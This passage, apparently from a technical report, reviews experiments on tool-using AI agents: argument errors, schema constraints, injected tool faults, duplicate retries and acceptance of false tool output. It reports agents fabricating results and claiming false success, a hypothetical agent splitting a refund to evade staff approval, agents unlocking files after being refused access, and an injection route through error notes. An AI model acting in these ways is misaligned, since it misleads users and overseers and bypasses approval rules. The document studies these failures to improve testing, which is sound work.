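Harder tasks take more calls, so the number of omitted parameters would rise somewhat even if the agent omitted them at a constant rate. Dividing by the total number of calls corrects for this. MiniMax-M2 omitted a parameter in about one call in 100 at level 5 and one in 11 at level 20, so it did become less reliable. GPT-5 went from one in 8 to one in 11. Its count rose only because it made more calls, and it already omitted parameters often in the easiest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted a parameter in about one call in 340 at level 20.

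Each model attempted the 60 tasks at each of these levels only once, so a few runs that repeated the same faulty call could account for a jump like Kimi K2.5's from 0.2 to 6.2.

A call can also have every parameter and still be wrong. At level 20, when Claude Opus 4.6 called tools that depended on earlier results, only 48.0% of its calls used values from the right earlier tools. For the weaker models, the figure was below 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 would score almost perfectly on a test that counts only missing parameters, even on tasks where it failed 29% of the time.

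### Incomplete tool descriptions

Sometimes the tool's description is incomplete. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (*More Vulnerable than You Think*, 2025) took 212 tasks that use public web services and had GPT-4 write complete documentation for the tools. They then removed the descriptions of what the tools do, the descriptions of the parameters, or both, and ran nine models under each condition.

Removing both tool and parameter descriptions lowered task completion by 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 62.0% to 56.9%. Eight of the nine models did worse without parameter descriptions than without tool descriptions. This makes sense because it is easier to tell what a tool named `issue_refund` does than which reasons a parameter named `reason` accepts.

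The differences are small for a test of this size. Each task counts for about half a percentage point, and two models did slightly better with no descriptions at all than with only the parameter descriptions missing. The experiment suggests that missing documentation does some harm, but it isn't enough to rank the kinds of documentation reliably.

Bandlamudi and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added one sample call to each tool's description. Across 134 cases with Mistral-Large, the share of cases without errors rose from 11% to 76%. Missing parameters fell from 21% of cases to 1%, and wrong types from 50% to 10%. Differences in what the two studies measured probably explain much of the contrast. Xiong and colleagues scored whether the agent completed the task, while Bandlamudi and colleagues compared every argument with the expected one. A sample call also shows conventions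 that names and descriptions often omit, such as whether the tool expects a status code as a number or as text.

Even the improved calls need checking. In the published example, the address hy@wd.net from the user's request appears in the improved call as hy@wdy.net. If this isn't a misprint, the model wrote a wrong value with the right type and format.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether agents notice a bad argument after sending it. They cut recorded runs short, added a faulty call as if the agent had made it, and let the agent continue. An empty parameter lowered the large Qwen2.5 model's task completion by 0.2 percentage points, and a wrong value lowered it by 13.0. The InternLM2.5 models showed a similar gap, the Llama 3.1 models a much smaller one, and GPT-4o almost none. The gap probably arises because a tool usually rejects an empty parameter, whereas a wrong value can produce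 a normal-looking answer to a different question.

### What schema-constrained generation guarantees

The strict modes mentioned earlier prevent some of these errors while the model is writing. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *schema-constrained generation*, a program sets the probability to zero for each token that would break the schema, so the next token comes from the rest. For example, if the schema requires the amount to be a number, a digit can follow `"amount":` but a quotation mark can't.

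Anthropic guarantees that the result is parseable, has the right types and includes every required field. OpenAI also guarantees that a field with a fixed list of values contains one of them. According to its guide, the exceptions are safety refusals and replies cut off at the length limit. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model using Structured Outputs scored 100% on the company's test of complex schemas, while an older model without it scored under 40%.

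This removes the first four classes in the table of argument errors, but it can turn a missing parameter, which the harness would have caught, into an invented value, which the harness may accept. Suppose the customer has given no order number. Once the model starts a call to `issue_refund`, it can't leave out `order_id`, so it has to write some text there. The model can still avoid this by asking the customer before it starts the call. A developer can also allow `order_id` to be null and have the harness respond to null by telling the model to ask.

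Numerical limits such as the shop's 500.00 maximum often fall outside the guarantee. AWS excludes minimum, maximum and the setting that would restrict an amount to whole cents. Some of Anthropic's helper libraries check the output against the original schema, which can catch 500.01, but only after the model has written it. Microsoft's *Structured outputs* (2024) listed minimum and maximum as unsupported for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, though this may have changed.

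Providers also react differently to a limit they can't enforce. According to dottxt, a vendor in this field, OpenAI's strict mode returns an error for an unsupported schema, while Google's Gemini silently ignores the unsupported part. A developer can test whether a limit of 500 is enforced by instructing the model to write a call for 500.01 and checking whether the call arrives unchanged.

Enforcing the limit during generation would create a new edge case. If a model had written `500.0` and was about to add a 1, the constraint would allow only a 0, and the refund would become 500.00 without any error. A model about to write 600 might have to stop after `60`. It is safer to let the model write any amount, then have the harness reject amounts over the limit with a message that states the limit.

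A schema can't guarantee that a permitted value is the right one. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) had 24 open-weight models write short programs that call web services, with and without constraints, on 395 tasks. The constraints reduced illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero. When the models already had the right address and only had to supply the arguments, average correctness rose from 26% to 57%. About 15% of the constrained programs didn't run, but most of the remaining failures were legal requests that did the wrong thing. Agents should do better than 57%, because filling in a tool call is easier than writing a program, but the same kind of error remains.

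To look for wrong values, Yeats and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to recognise faulty calls from the model's internal activations. With the 70-billion-parameter models, a probe set to catch 90% of faulty calls also flagged about a third of the correct ones. That false-alarm rate might be acceptable for choosing which refunds a person should review, but it is too high for blocking calls automatically.

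### A refund of 500.01

Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine that cost $500.01 and asks for a full refund. The request is reasonable, but the refund tool's limit is $500.00. The agent could respond in at least five ways.

| Outcome | What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | makes no call, explains the limit and offers to involve staff | correct |
| Question | asks whether the customer would accept 500.00 or prefers to wait for staff | correct |
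| Silent reduction | refunds 500.00 without mentioning the difference | failure |
| Splitting | refunds 500.00, then 0.01 | failure, unless the shop allows it |
| Accepted invalid call | requests 500.01, and the service pays it | failure by the agent and the service |

A question is correct only if the answer could change what happens next. Asking the customer to repeat the amount would be a failure, because they have already stated it.

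The silent reduction is a failure because the agent changed the request without permission. It passes every schema check and costs the customer only one cent, but an agent that does this at 500.01 may also do it at 900. If the agent's closing message confirms a refund of 500.01, the agent has also fabricated the result.

An agent that splits a large refund into smaller ones also makes only valid calls. Whether this is wrong depends on why the limit exists. If staff must approve any refund above 500 dollars, two smaller refunds evade the approval. If the payment company caps each transaction, splitting may be the right solution. The schema gives the limit but not the reason for it, so the tester has to find out the shop's rule before scoring the run.

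In the last case, the customer receives the right amount. An oracle that only compares the payment with the price of the coffee machine would pass the run, even though the agent ignored a limit in the tool's schema and the service failed to enforce it. Sending 500.01 directly to a test copy of the service shows whether the service enforces the limit. If the service rejects the agent's call, no money moves, and the verdict depends on whether the agent then explains the limit or tries one of the bad alternatives.

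None of the experiments above tests numbers on both sides of a limit while keeping the rest of the request the same, so they provide little evidence about which of these outcomes is common. Bandlamudi and colleagues extracted limits such as maximum values when generating test calls, but they reported errors by class, not by distance from a limit. Their scoring also rewards copying values from the request. One test sentence is a request for a support ticket with status 302 and priority 16, and the expected call contains both numbers, so an agent that questioned them would have been marked wrong.

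In a direct experiment, a tester could send the same request with amounts of $499.99, $500.00, $500.01, $501, $600 and $5,000,000, each for an item of that price. The tester could repeat this with the limit in the schema, only in the tool's description, and nowhere the model can see it. Running each combination ten times would take 180 runs per model, or an hour and a half at 30 seconds per run. The tester would score each run from the payment records, the agent's messages to the customer and the shop's rule on splitting.

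## Experiments with tool errors the agent can see

A correct tool call can still fail because the refund service is overloaded or rejects the agent's account. Such failures are too rare and irregular to wait for, so testers cause them with a *fault injector*, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and replaces some tool responses.

### How a fault injector works

The injector intercepts each tool call and checks it against a rule, such as "the first call to `issue_refund`". If the call doesn't match, the injector passes it on to the tool and returns the real response. If it matches, the injector returns a prepared error, such as HTTP status 503 with the message "Service Temporarily Unavailable". The model receives the same text that a real failure would produce.

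The tester can make a fault transient by writing a rule that matches only the first call, or permanent by matching every call. The tester must also decide whether the injector intervenes before or after the service acts. If the injector blocks a refund call and returns a timeout, no money moves. If it lets the call through and replaces the confirmation with a timeout, the model receives the same message, but the customer already has the money.

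An injected fault tests the agent only if the agent calls the faulty tool. In Kraishan's experiments, now a benchmark called Loud/Quiet, the injector was set to remove a tool in 384 trials, but the agent called that tool in only 71% of them. ToolMaze reduces this problem by attaching a fault to a group of equivalent tools and breaking whichever one the agent calls first. The others keep working, so the agent can still get around the fault by using one of them.

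### The right action for each error

| Tool response | Usual meaning | What the refund agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 429, too many requests | calls are arriving too fast | wait, then repeat the call |
| 503, service unavailable | the service is briefly down or overloaded | wait, then repeat the call |
| 400, "amount must be at most 500.00" | an argument breaks a rule | explain the limit, and correct the amount only if the customer agrees |
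| 403, forbidden | the agent lacks permission | stop and tell the customer |
| 404, not found | the order or the tool doesn't exist | check the order number, or report that the tool is missing |
| Timeout | no answer arrived in time | find out whether the refund went through before repeating the call |

An agent that responds to every tool error the same way will mishandle some of them. An agent that always retries will repeat a forbidden call until it runs out of steps, while one that always stops will fail to issue a refund because of a one-second outage.

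Some error codes aren't enough to decide whether to retry a call. ToolMaze uses 404 for a tool that has permanently disappeared, whereas the automatic error classifier from Woo and colleagues leaves 404 unclassified. A 500 error means that something went wrong inside the service, but not whether it happened before or after the service paid a refund, for example. ToolMaze lists 500 among its transient errors, which is reasonable for a tool that only reads data but risky for one that moves money, because a retry could repeat the payment.

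### When a retry acts twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents repeat an action that has already taken effect. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and keeps a ledger of every action that takes effect. Each task requires the agent to perform every action exactly once. The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate action for six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones.

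| What the injector did | Leading models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Let the action take effect, then returned a timeout | 0.5 | 18 |
| Let the action take effect, then returned a 500 error | 8 | 47 |
| Returned a timeout, and let the action take effect 90 seconds later | 56 | about 70 |
| Delivered the call to the service twice and returned a success | 74 | 75 |

The leading models handled the ordinary timeout well because they checked the service's records before trying again. That check fails if the original request is still in transit. Suppose `issue_refund` times out and the agent finds no refund in the records. The request may have been lost, or it may arrive a minute later, and the agent can't tell which. If it always resends the refund to make sure the customer is paid, it will pay twice when the original request arrives late. Li proves that no amount of checking can avoid this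 problem unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit.

Waiting helps when that limit is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking completed 99% of runs without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the figure was only 84%, even with a one-hour wait.

A more reliable remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of acting a second time. In the standard version of LIMBO, most tools don't accept keys. When every tool that needed a key accepted one, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault. For four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% with delayed actions and from 74% to 7% with double deliveries. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had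 sent its first attempt without a key. For `issue_refund`, the harness should therefore create the key itself and reuse it on every retry of the same refund.

The harness can also cause duplicates. Many software libraries automatically retry a failed call before the model sees any error. With automatic retries switched on, the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

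LIMBO's refund tool ignores repeated refunds, so these figures come from other actions, such as emails, posts and deployments. They indicate the risk for a refund tool without that protection. They may understate it, because the tasks told the agent to act exactly once, and customers don't usually say that to a shop. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could have resolved.

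### How ToolMaze is built

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests whether an agent can find another way to finish a task after a tool fails. Its 270 tools imitate real services in finance, travel, office work, shopping, home devices and general use. They return fixed answers from stored tables, so every model faces the same conditions. In one task, a user asks for Apple's share price in euros, and the agent has to look up the price and convert it.

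The 400 tasks fall into four levels of 100, according to how many routes lead to the result.

| Level | Structure | Average calls on a valid route | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | one chain of tools, no alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | one step has a direct substitute | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | two separate chains of tools can perform one step | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | several steps have alternatives | 11.0 | 6 |

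Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either visible or silent and either transient or permanent. That makes 2,000 runs per model and prompt. The visible transient errors include 429, 503 and 504, and the visible permanent ones include 403, 404 and 410. For silent faults, a model generated wrong data that common sense or basic logic should expose, such as a negative price or a count of ten beside an empty list.

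The agents received one of two prompts. The standard prompt contains instructions to complete every part of the task and take every fact from a tool. The other adds a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and a note that different tools may do the same job. It also adds instructions to consider whether the data makes sense and to stop and report if nothing works.

### Success rates in ToolMaze

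| Success rate (%) | No fault | Visible, transient | Visible, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.75 | 6.0 |
| with warning | 76.25 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30.0 | 6.75 | 9.0 |
| with warning | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.5 | 43.25 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68.0 | 34.75 | 12.0 | 9.75 |
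| with warning | 68.0 | 71.25 | 46.75 | 25.5 | 19.75 |

Zhu and colleagues say the warning applies only to runs with faults, so the two no-fault figures for each model are best read as repeats of the same test. Across the nine models, the two figures differ by up to 3.5 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much a score can change by chance.

Visible transient errors are the easiest to overcome because the tool works again on the second call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost 28 points to them under the standard prompt, but less than one point when the prompt included the warning. The model could recover, but it often didn't try without the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered well under either prompt. Since a few added sentences can help one model a lot and another hardly at all, developers should test both prompts.

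Permanent errors are harder because the agent must find a substitute or recognise that none exists. Under the standard prompt, Claude's success rate was 55% at level C2, where a direct substitute was available, 23% at C3, where the agent had to switch to a different chain of tools, and 6% at C1.

C1 tasks have no substitute, so the agent can succeed only by stopping and reporting the failure. The standard prompt never mentions stopping, and it tells the agent not to skip any part of the task. With that prompt, none of the nine models succeeded in more than 9% of C1 tasks. With the warning, which tells the agent to stop, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60% and Claude 21%. Part of the low score is therefore due to the missing instruction. Anyone who wants an agent to stop after a refusal should put that in the prompt before concluding that the model can't do it.

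Silent faults reduced success the most, because agents mostly accept data that looks normal.

### Recovery rate, recovery cost and model size

The success rate combines two abilities: doing the task and dealing with the fault. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues calculate a recovery rate:

recovery rate = runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered ÷ runs in which the agent met the fault

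Recovery means repeating the call after a transient fault, switching to a working alternative, or stopping when no alternative exists. An agent that recovers and then makes an unrelated mistake still counts as recovered. For example, with visible transient faults and no warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered in 85% of the runs in which it encountered the fault but completed 68% of all tasks. With the warning, the nine models' average recovery rates were 81% for visible transient faults, 38% for visible permanent ones, 28% for silent transient ones and 18% for silent permanent ones.

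The benchmark also measures recovery cost, which compares the number of calls the agent made after the fault with the minimum needed. An agent that makes eight calls when four would do has a recovery cost of 0.5. A failed run always has a recovery cost of 1, however few calls the agent made. The average therefore rises when fewer runs succeed, so a high average doesn't by itself show that agents waste calls.

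Zhu and colleagues found that recovery from faults improved with model size, but more slowly than ordinary task success. They fitted a line to the scores of six open-weight models against size, measured in *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each tenfold increase in size, success without faults rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88, a 3.66-fold difference.

The ratio is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The six models come from four developers, so the line partly compares training methods. Two are Qwen3.5 models that differ about elevenfold in size. Their success rates without faults were 41.5% and 42.0% in one set of runs and 38.0% and 44.5% in the other, whereas the line predicts a gain of almost 19 points. The data support the weaker conclusion that models that do better on ordinary tasks may not be much better at recovering from faults.

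### Single faults and random failure rates

Loud/Quiet reports milder effects from visible errors. Kraishan tested six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families on 24 tasks, with one fault per run. A run counts as recovered if it ends in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. The baseline is how often two fault-free runs end in the same state.

| Fault | Ended in the fault-free state | Extra steps | Called the same tool three or more times in a row |
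|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.0 | not measured |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.5 | 21.4% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.9 | 17.6% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.5 | 12.5% |

Of the three faults, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Agents noticed all three about equally often, so the difference came from what they could do next. Most repeated calls used changed arguments. Agents made identical calls three times in a row in under 2% of trials, so endless loops were rare.

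The prompts may explain part of the contrast with ToolMaze. Loud/Quiet tells every agent in its prompt to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaves unexpectedly, so its results resemble ToolMaze's results with the warning. Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check each result, but it made no measurable difference on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 tested.

Loud/Quiet tested a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before acting, and an ordinary model from each family. Across all faults, including silent ones, the reasoning models changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points) but were less likely to treat the result as a problem (by 9.3 points). They recovered no more often than the ordinary models. The models were allowed only a little reasoning and are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

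A tester can make every call fail with a fixed probability instead of planning a single fault. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with scheduling tasks, where an agent fills empty places in a timetable while respecting limits such as total cost. They rejected tool calls at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B planned university courses. Scores fell at 0.1 and further at 0.3, with the largest drops in timetables that had many empty places or many misleading options.

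Making calls fail at random resembles an unreliable network, but it exposes longer tasks to more faults. At a failure rate of 0.1, an agent that makes five calls has a 41% chance of meeting at least one failure, and an agent that makes 50 calls has a 99.5% chance. In AgentCE-Bench, this model averaged 156 steps per task across all subjects, or about 16 rejected calls per task if each step is one call. The larger decline on hard tasks may therefore come as much from the number of faults as from difficulty handling them. The experiment also covers only one model and one subject, with one task per combination of settings. Testers who use random failure rates should record how many faults each run contained and compare runs with similar numbers.

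Other benchmarks vary what the injector disrupts. Kraishan describes ReliabilityBench as combining timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed schemas in four simulated domains. AgentNoiseBench adds noise to both users' messages and tool responses, according to Zhu and colleagues. AgentChaos disrupts the connection between the harness and the language model. Woo and colleagues cite drops of up to 50 percentage points in success rates from AgentChaos, but these involve failures of the model service, which an agent can't handle the way it would handle a failed tool.

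### Where the error message appears

A harness can leave an error in the tool response or repeat it elsewhere in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested whether this choice changes what the model does next, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first experiment, each model received 60 invented scenarios with transient, correctable and unfixable errors.

When the error stayed in the tool response, five of the six main models each repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message. With this change, the same five models acted correctly almost every time after the two fixable kinds of error. Adding a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped most models. Four of the six models did better when the same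 advice was in the note than when it was in the tool response.

As a side effect, removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop after an error they couldn't fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of these cases with the original conversation and in 2% with the failed call removed. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. For most other models, the choice between these two forms made little difference.

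The researchers then built this form, including the advice, into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze's visible errors. Success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient faults, where Qwen3-8B's success rose from 3% to 43%. These figures combine the effects of the new position and the advice.

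The software produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. It gives no advice about a missing tool, the only visible fault that clearly reduces recovery in that benchmark. It also changes only the model's next step, while Loud/Quiet scores the state at the end of a long conversation.

In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access, and it was more honest about the refusal with the software switched on. With the software, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without the software, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the other runs, the models wrote a file of results that they must have invented.

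This change made some models worse in some conditions, so developers should test it on their own model before adopting it. It could also let an attacker who controls the text of an error pass instructions to the agent through the note, because models tend to give a user's message more authority than a tool's output.

### What an error message should contain

The software in these tests had to infer the kind of error from its wording. It gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, no advice for 66.3% and wrong advice for 3.9%. A comparison program that was given the exact injected fault raised success by a further 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. The tool's developer usually has this information, so the simplest improvement is to include it in the error message.

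Earlier experiments cited by Woo and colleagues mostly support the same conclusion. Feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. An audit of MCP servers found that standard fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy. For agents that write database queries, however, raw error messages worked about as well as carefully rewritten ones, perhaps because a database error often already identifies the faulty part of the query.

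For a tool that moves money, the error message should also state whether the action took effect. After a 503 error, the refund service might tell the agent how to retry safely: "No money has moved. The service is busy. Wait 30 seconds, then repeat this call with the same key." After a refusal, the message should name the missing permission and state that repeating the call won't help.

If the harness doesn't know the outcome of a call, its message should state this without promising anything more. LIMBO included a protective layer that told the model it would check the records before allowing an identical retry. With this assurance, the share of delayed-action runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help fell from 12% to 3%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The check couldn't detect requests still in transit, so the assurance led the model to retry unsafely when it would otherwise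 have been cautious.

### Training agents to recover

Developers can also train a model on examples of agents recovering from errors. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected failures into recorded tool-using runs and cut each failed run short at the error. GPT-5 then wrote a continuation in which the agent recovered. The researchers trained four open models on more than 50,000 such runs. When a trained agent meets an error, PALADIN also finds the most similar of more than 55 example failures and applies the recovery action listed for it.

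| Recovery rate (%) | Before training | PALADIN without the example collection | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

The training accounts for a large part of the gain in every model, and looking up examples adds 15 to 31 points. False claims of success also became rarer. Gemma-3-12B claimed success after 71% of failures before training and 17% afterwards. It also needed more steps after training, about 3.2 per task instead of 2.1, which is reasonable if the extra calls are safe to make.

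These results probably overstate what training would achieve with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools during the tests and graded the answers, so a model could score well by learning the kind of recovery that GPT-5 prefers. The researchers also tested the models on errors missing from the example collection, but the reported recovery rates match those of the main test to the first decimal place for all four models. This second test therefore adds little independent evidence that the skill transfers to new errors. A stronger test would run the trained models on ToolMaze, where the tools return fixed answers and a program that had no part in the training injects the faults.

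## Experiments with tool responses that look valid but are wrong

Silent failures, which return a valid-looking response instead of an error message, caused the lowest success rates in ToolMaze. They include partial data, empty results, false values and success messages for actions that never happened.

To test how an agent handles tool responses that look valid but are wrong, a fault injector lets the tool run and then alters its response, leaving the underlying records unchanged. The tester knows both the true value and the false one, so they can look for either in the agent's final answer. Among runs with an altered response, the *adoption rate* is the share in which the agent relies on the false content.

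### Partial data in RetryRealistic

Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, a test environment that uses real files, databases and web requests. When a file is locked, the operating system itself refuses access. The agent has eight tools, which read files, write files, list folders, check whether a file exists, run shell commands, query a database, send web requests and do arithmetic. There are 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls needed ranges from two to seven. Each task has an alternative route to the right answer.

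The researchers ran each of four agents three times on every task with each compatible fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate model compared every final answer with the known right one.

| Percentage of runs with a fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
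| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

The results also varied with the kind of fault.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
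| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Command failed | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

The revenue report described earlier is an example of partial data. The agent received half of the rows and correctly added them up to 32,000 dollars, but the total for the whole file was 48,750. Nothing about 32,000 looks odd, and adding the same rows again would give the same total. To find the mistake, the agent would have to compare the number of rows it received with the number in the file. A tool that returned the file's row count with the data would make the failure visible.

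Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault, more than the model, determines how an agent fails. In their analysis, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so both leave most of it unexplained. The conclusion depends heavily on one fault, partial data. Without it, fabrication ranges from 6% to 16% across faults, compared with 6% to 26% across models.

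Agents rarely answered correctly after permission errors because the file really was locked. When the researchers let agents change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. RetryRealistic counts unlocking the file as a recovery, but in a company, an agent that does this after being refused access may have broken a rule.

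Incomplete responses also occur in real tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools from the scientific collection ToolUniverse. Many of the silent failures it confirmed involved gaps in the amount or scope of the information returned. The audit looked for likely failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

### Why agents accept partial data

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts the damaged data when it first arrives, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on that data. With permanent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried it at least three times. This is evidence against the rival explanation that agents invent an answer under pressure after several failed attempts, because fabrication should then rise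 with the number of retries.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because a call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so all those runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the tool denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried. The figures are evidence against the pressure explanation, but they don't show that retrying makes an agent more honest.

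The runs with partial or malformed data are more direct evidence. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would have returned the same damaged data, so these agents needed another source.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only whether the tool returned partial data, a valid but empty result or an explicit denial.

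| Response | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2 | 22.8 | 42.0 |
| Empty result | 19.8 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| Denial | 16.0 | 23.5 | 60.5 |

The rate of honest failures hardly changed, so with a denial, correct answers mostly replaced fabricated ones. This is probably because agents looked for the data elsewhere when told plainly that it was unavailable. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 37% with partial data and 33% with a denial.

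Agents also fabricated less when they reasoned in writing before acting. When the researchers removed this step, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same.

### Empty results

An empty result is harder to interpret than a refusal because it can be the right answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, one company's job search accepted `fellowship` and `part_time` as job types, but returned a success code and no rows for `internship` and `freelance`. An agent relying on this response would wrongly report that there are no internships.

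The benchmark in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) includes tool responses that look valid but are wrong. It has 1,024 items and covers eight kinds of tool failure, only two of which carry an error signal. One of its empty responses has the status "ok", no data and a message that the query ran and found no rows. The agent has to recognise that this response contains no evidence.

A service can often remove the ambiguity by returning an error for a filter value it doesn't recognise. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier work in which an explicit error flag eliminated fabrication for API tools. It adds that a search tool can't set such a flag, because it can't detect when its results lack the answer.

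### False values from three tools

Damaged data is only one kind of silent failure. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models complete, well-formed responses with false content. They tested three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor for the current one.
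- **Sub-agent.** Agents asked a second model to summarise papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers made every number in the output up to twice as large or as small, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

| Average across 14 models (%) | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
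|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption rate | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Adoption rate where the model was right without the tool | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |

Models differed most with the code executor, where adoption ranged from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Agents sometimes adopted even absurd content. They adopted unrelated answers from search results, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, 12.6% of the time. They adopted executor output that was off by more than a factor of two 24.5% of the time.

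Errors also carried over from one tool to the next. In 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct responses. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false responses.

A smaller test used 90 of the search questions with four stronger models: Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases overall, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered correctly without the tool. Each question ran only once per condition, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 14% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 5's 33%. The test can't show whether models released since then do better.

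### Whether agents should trust their tools

Tools exist to supply information that a model lacks, so a high adoption rate may only show that agents use them as intended. For example, a model trained before an election should rely on a current news report, not its training data, for the result. The table therefore has a separate row for questions that each model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. On these questions, the false response replaced a correct answer that the model could already give.

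This only partly answers the objection for web search. A model can't reliably identify which facts from its training are out of date, and the researchers altered the results of every search, so searching again would have returned the same false information. But agents also abandoned correct answers about facts that can't change. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after receiving the altered results.

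The objection is weakest for arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89.3% of the problems on its own but adopted the executor's false result on 59.2% of the problems it could solve. The injector changed every number the executor printed, so an agent could have exposed the fault by running a sum with a known answer.

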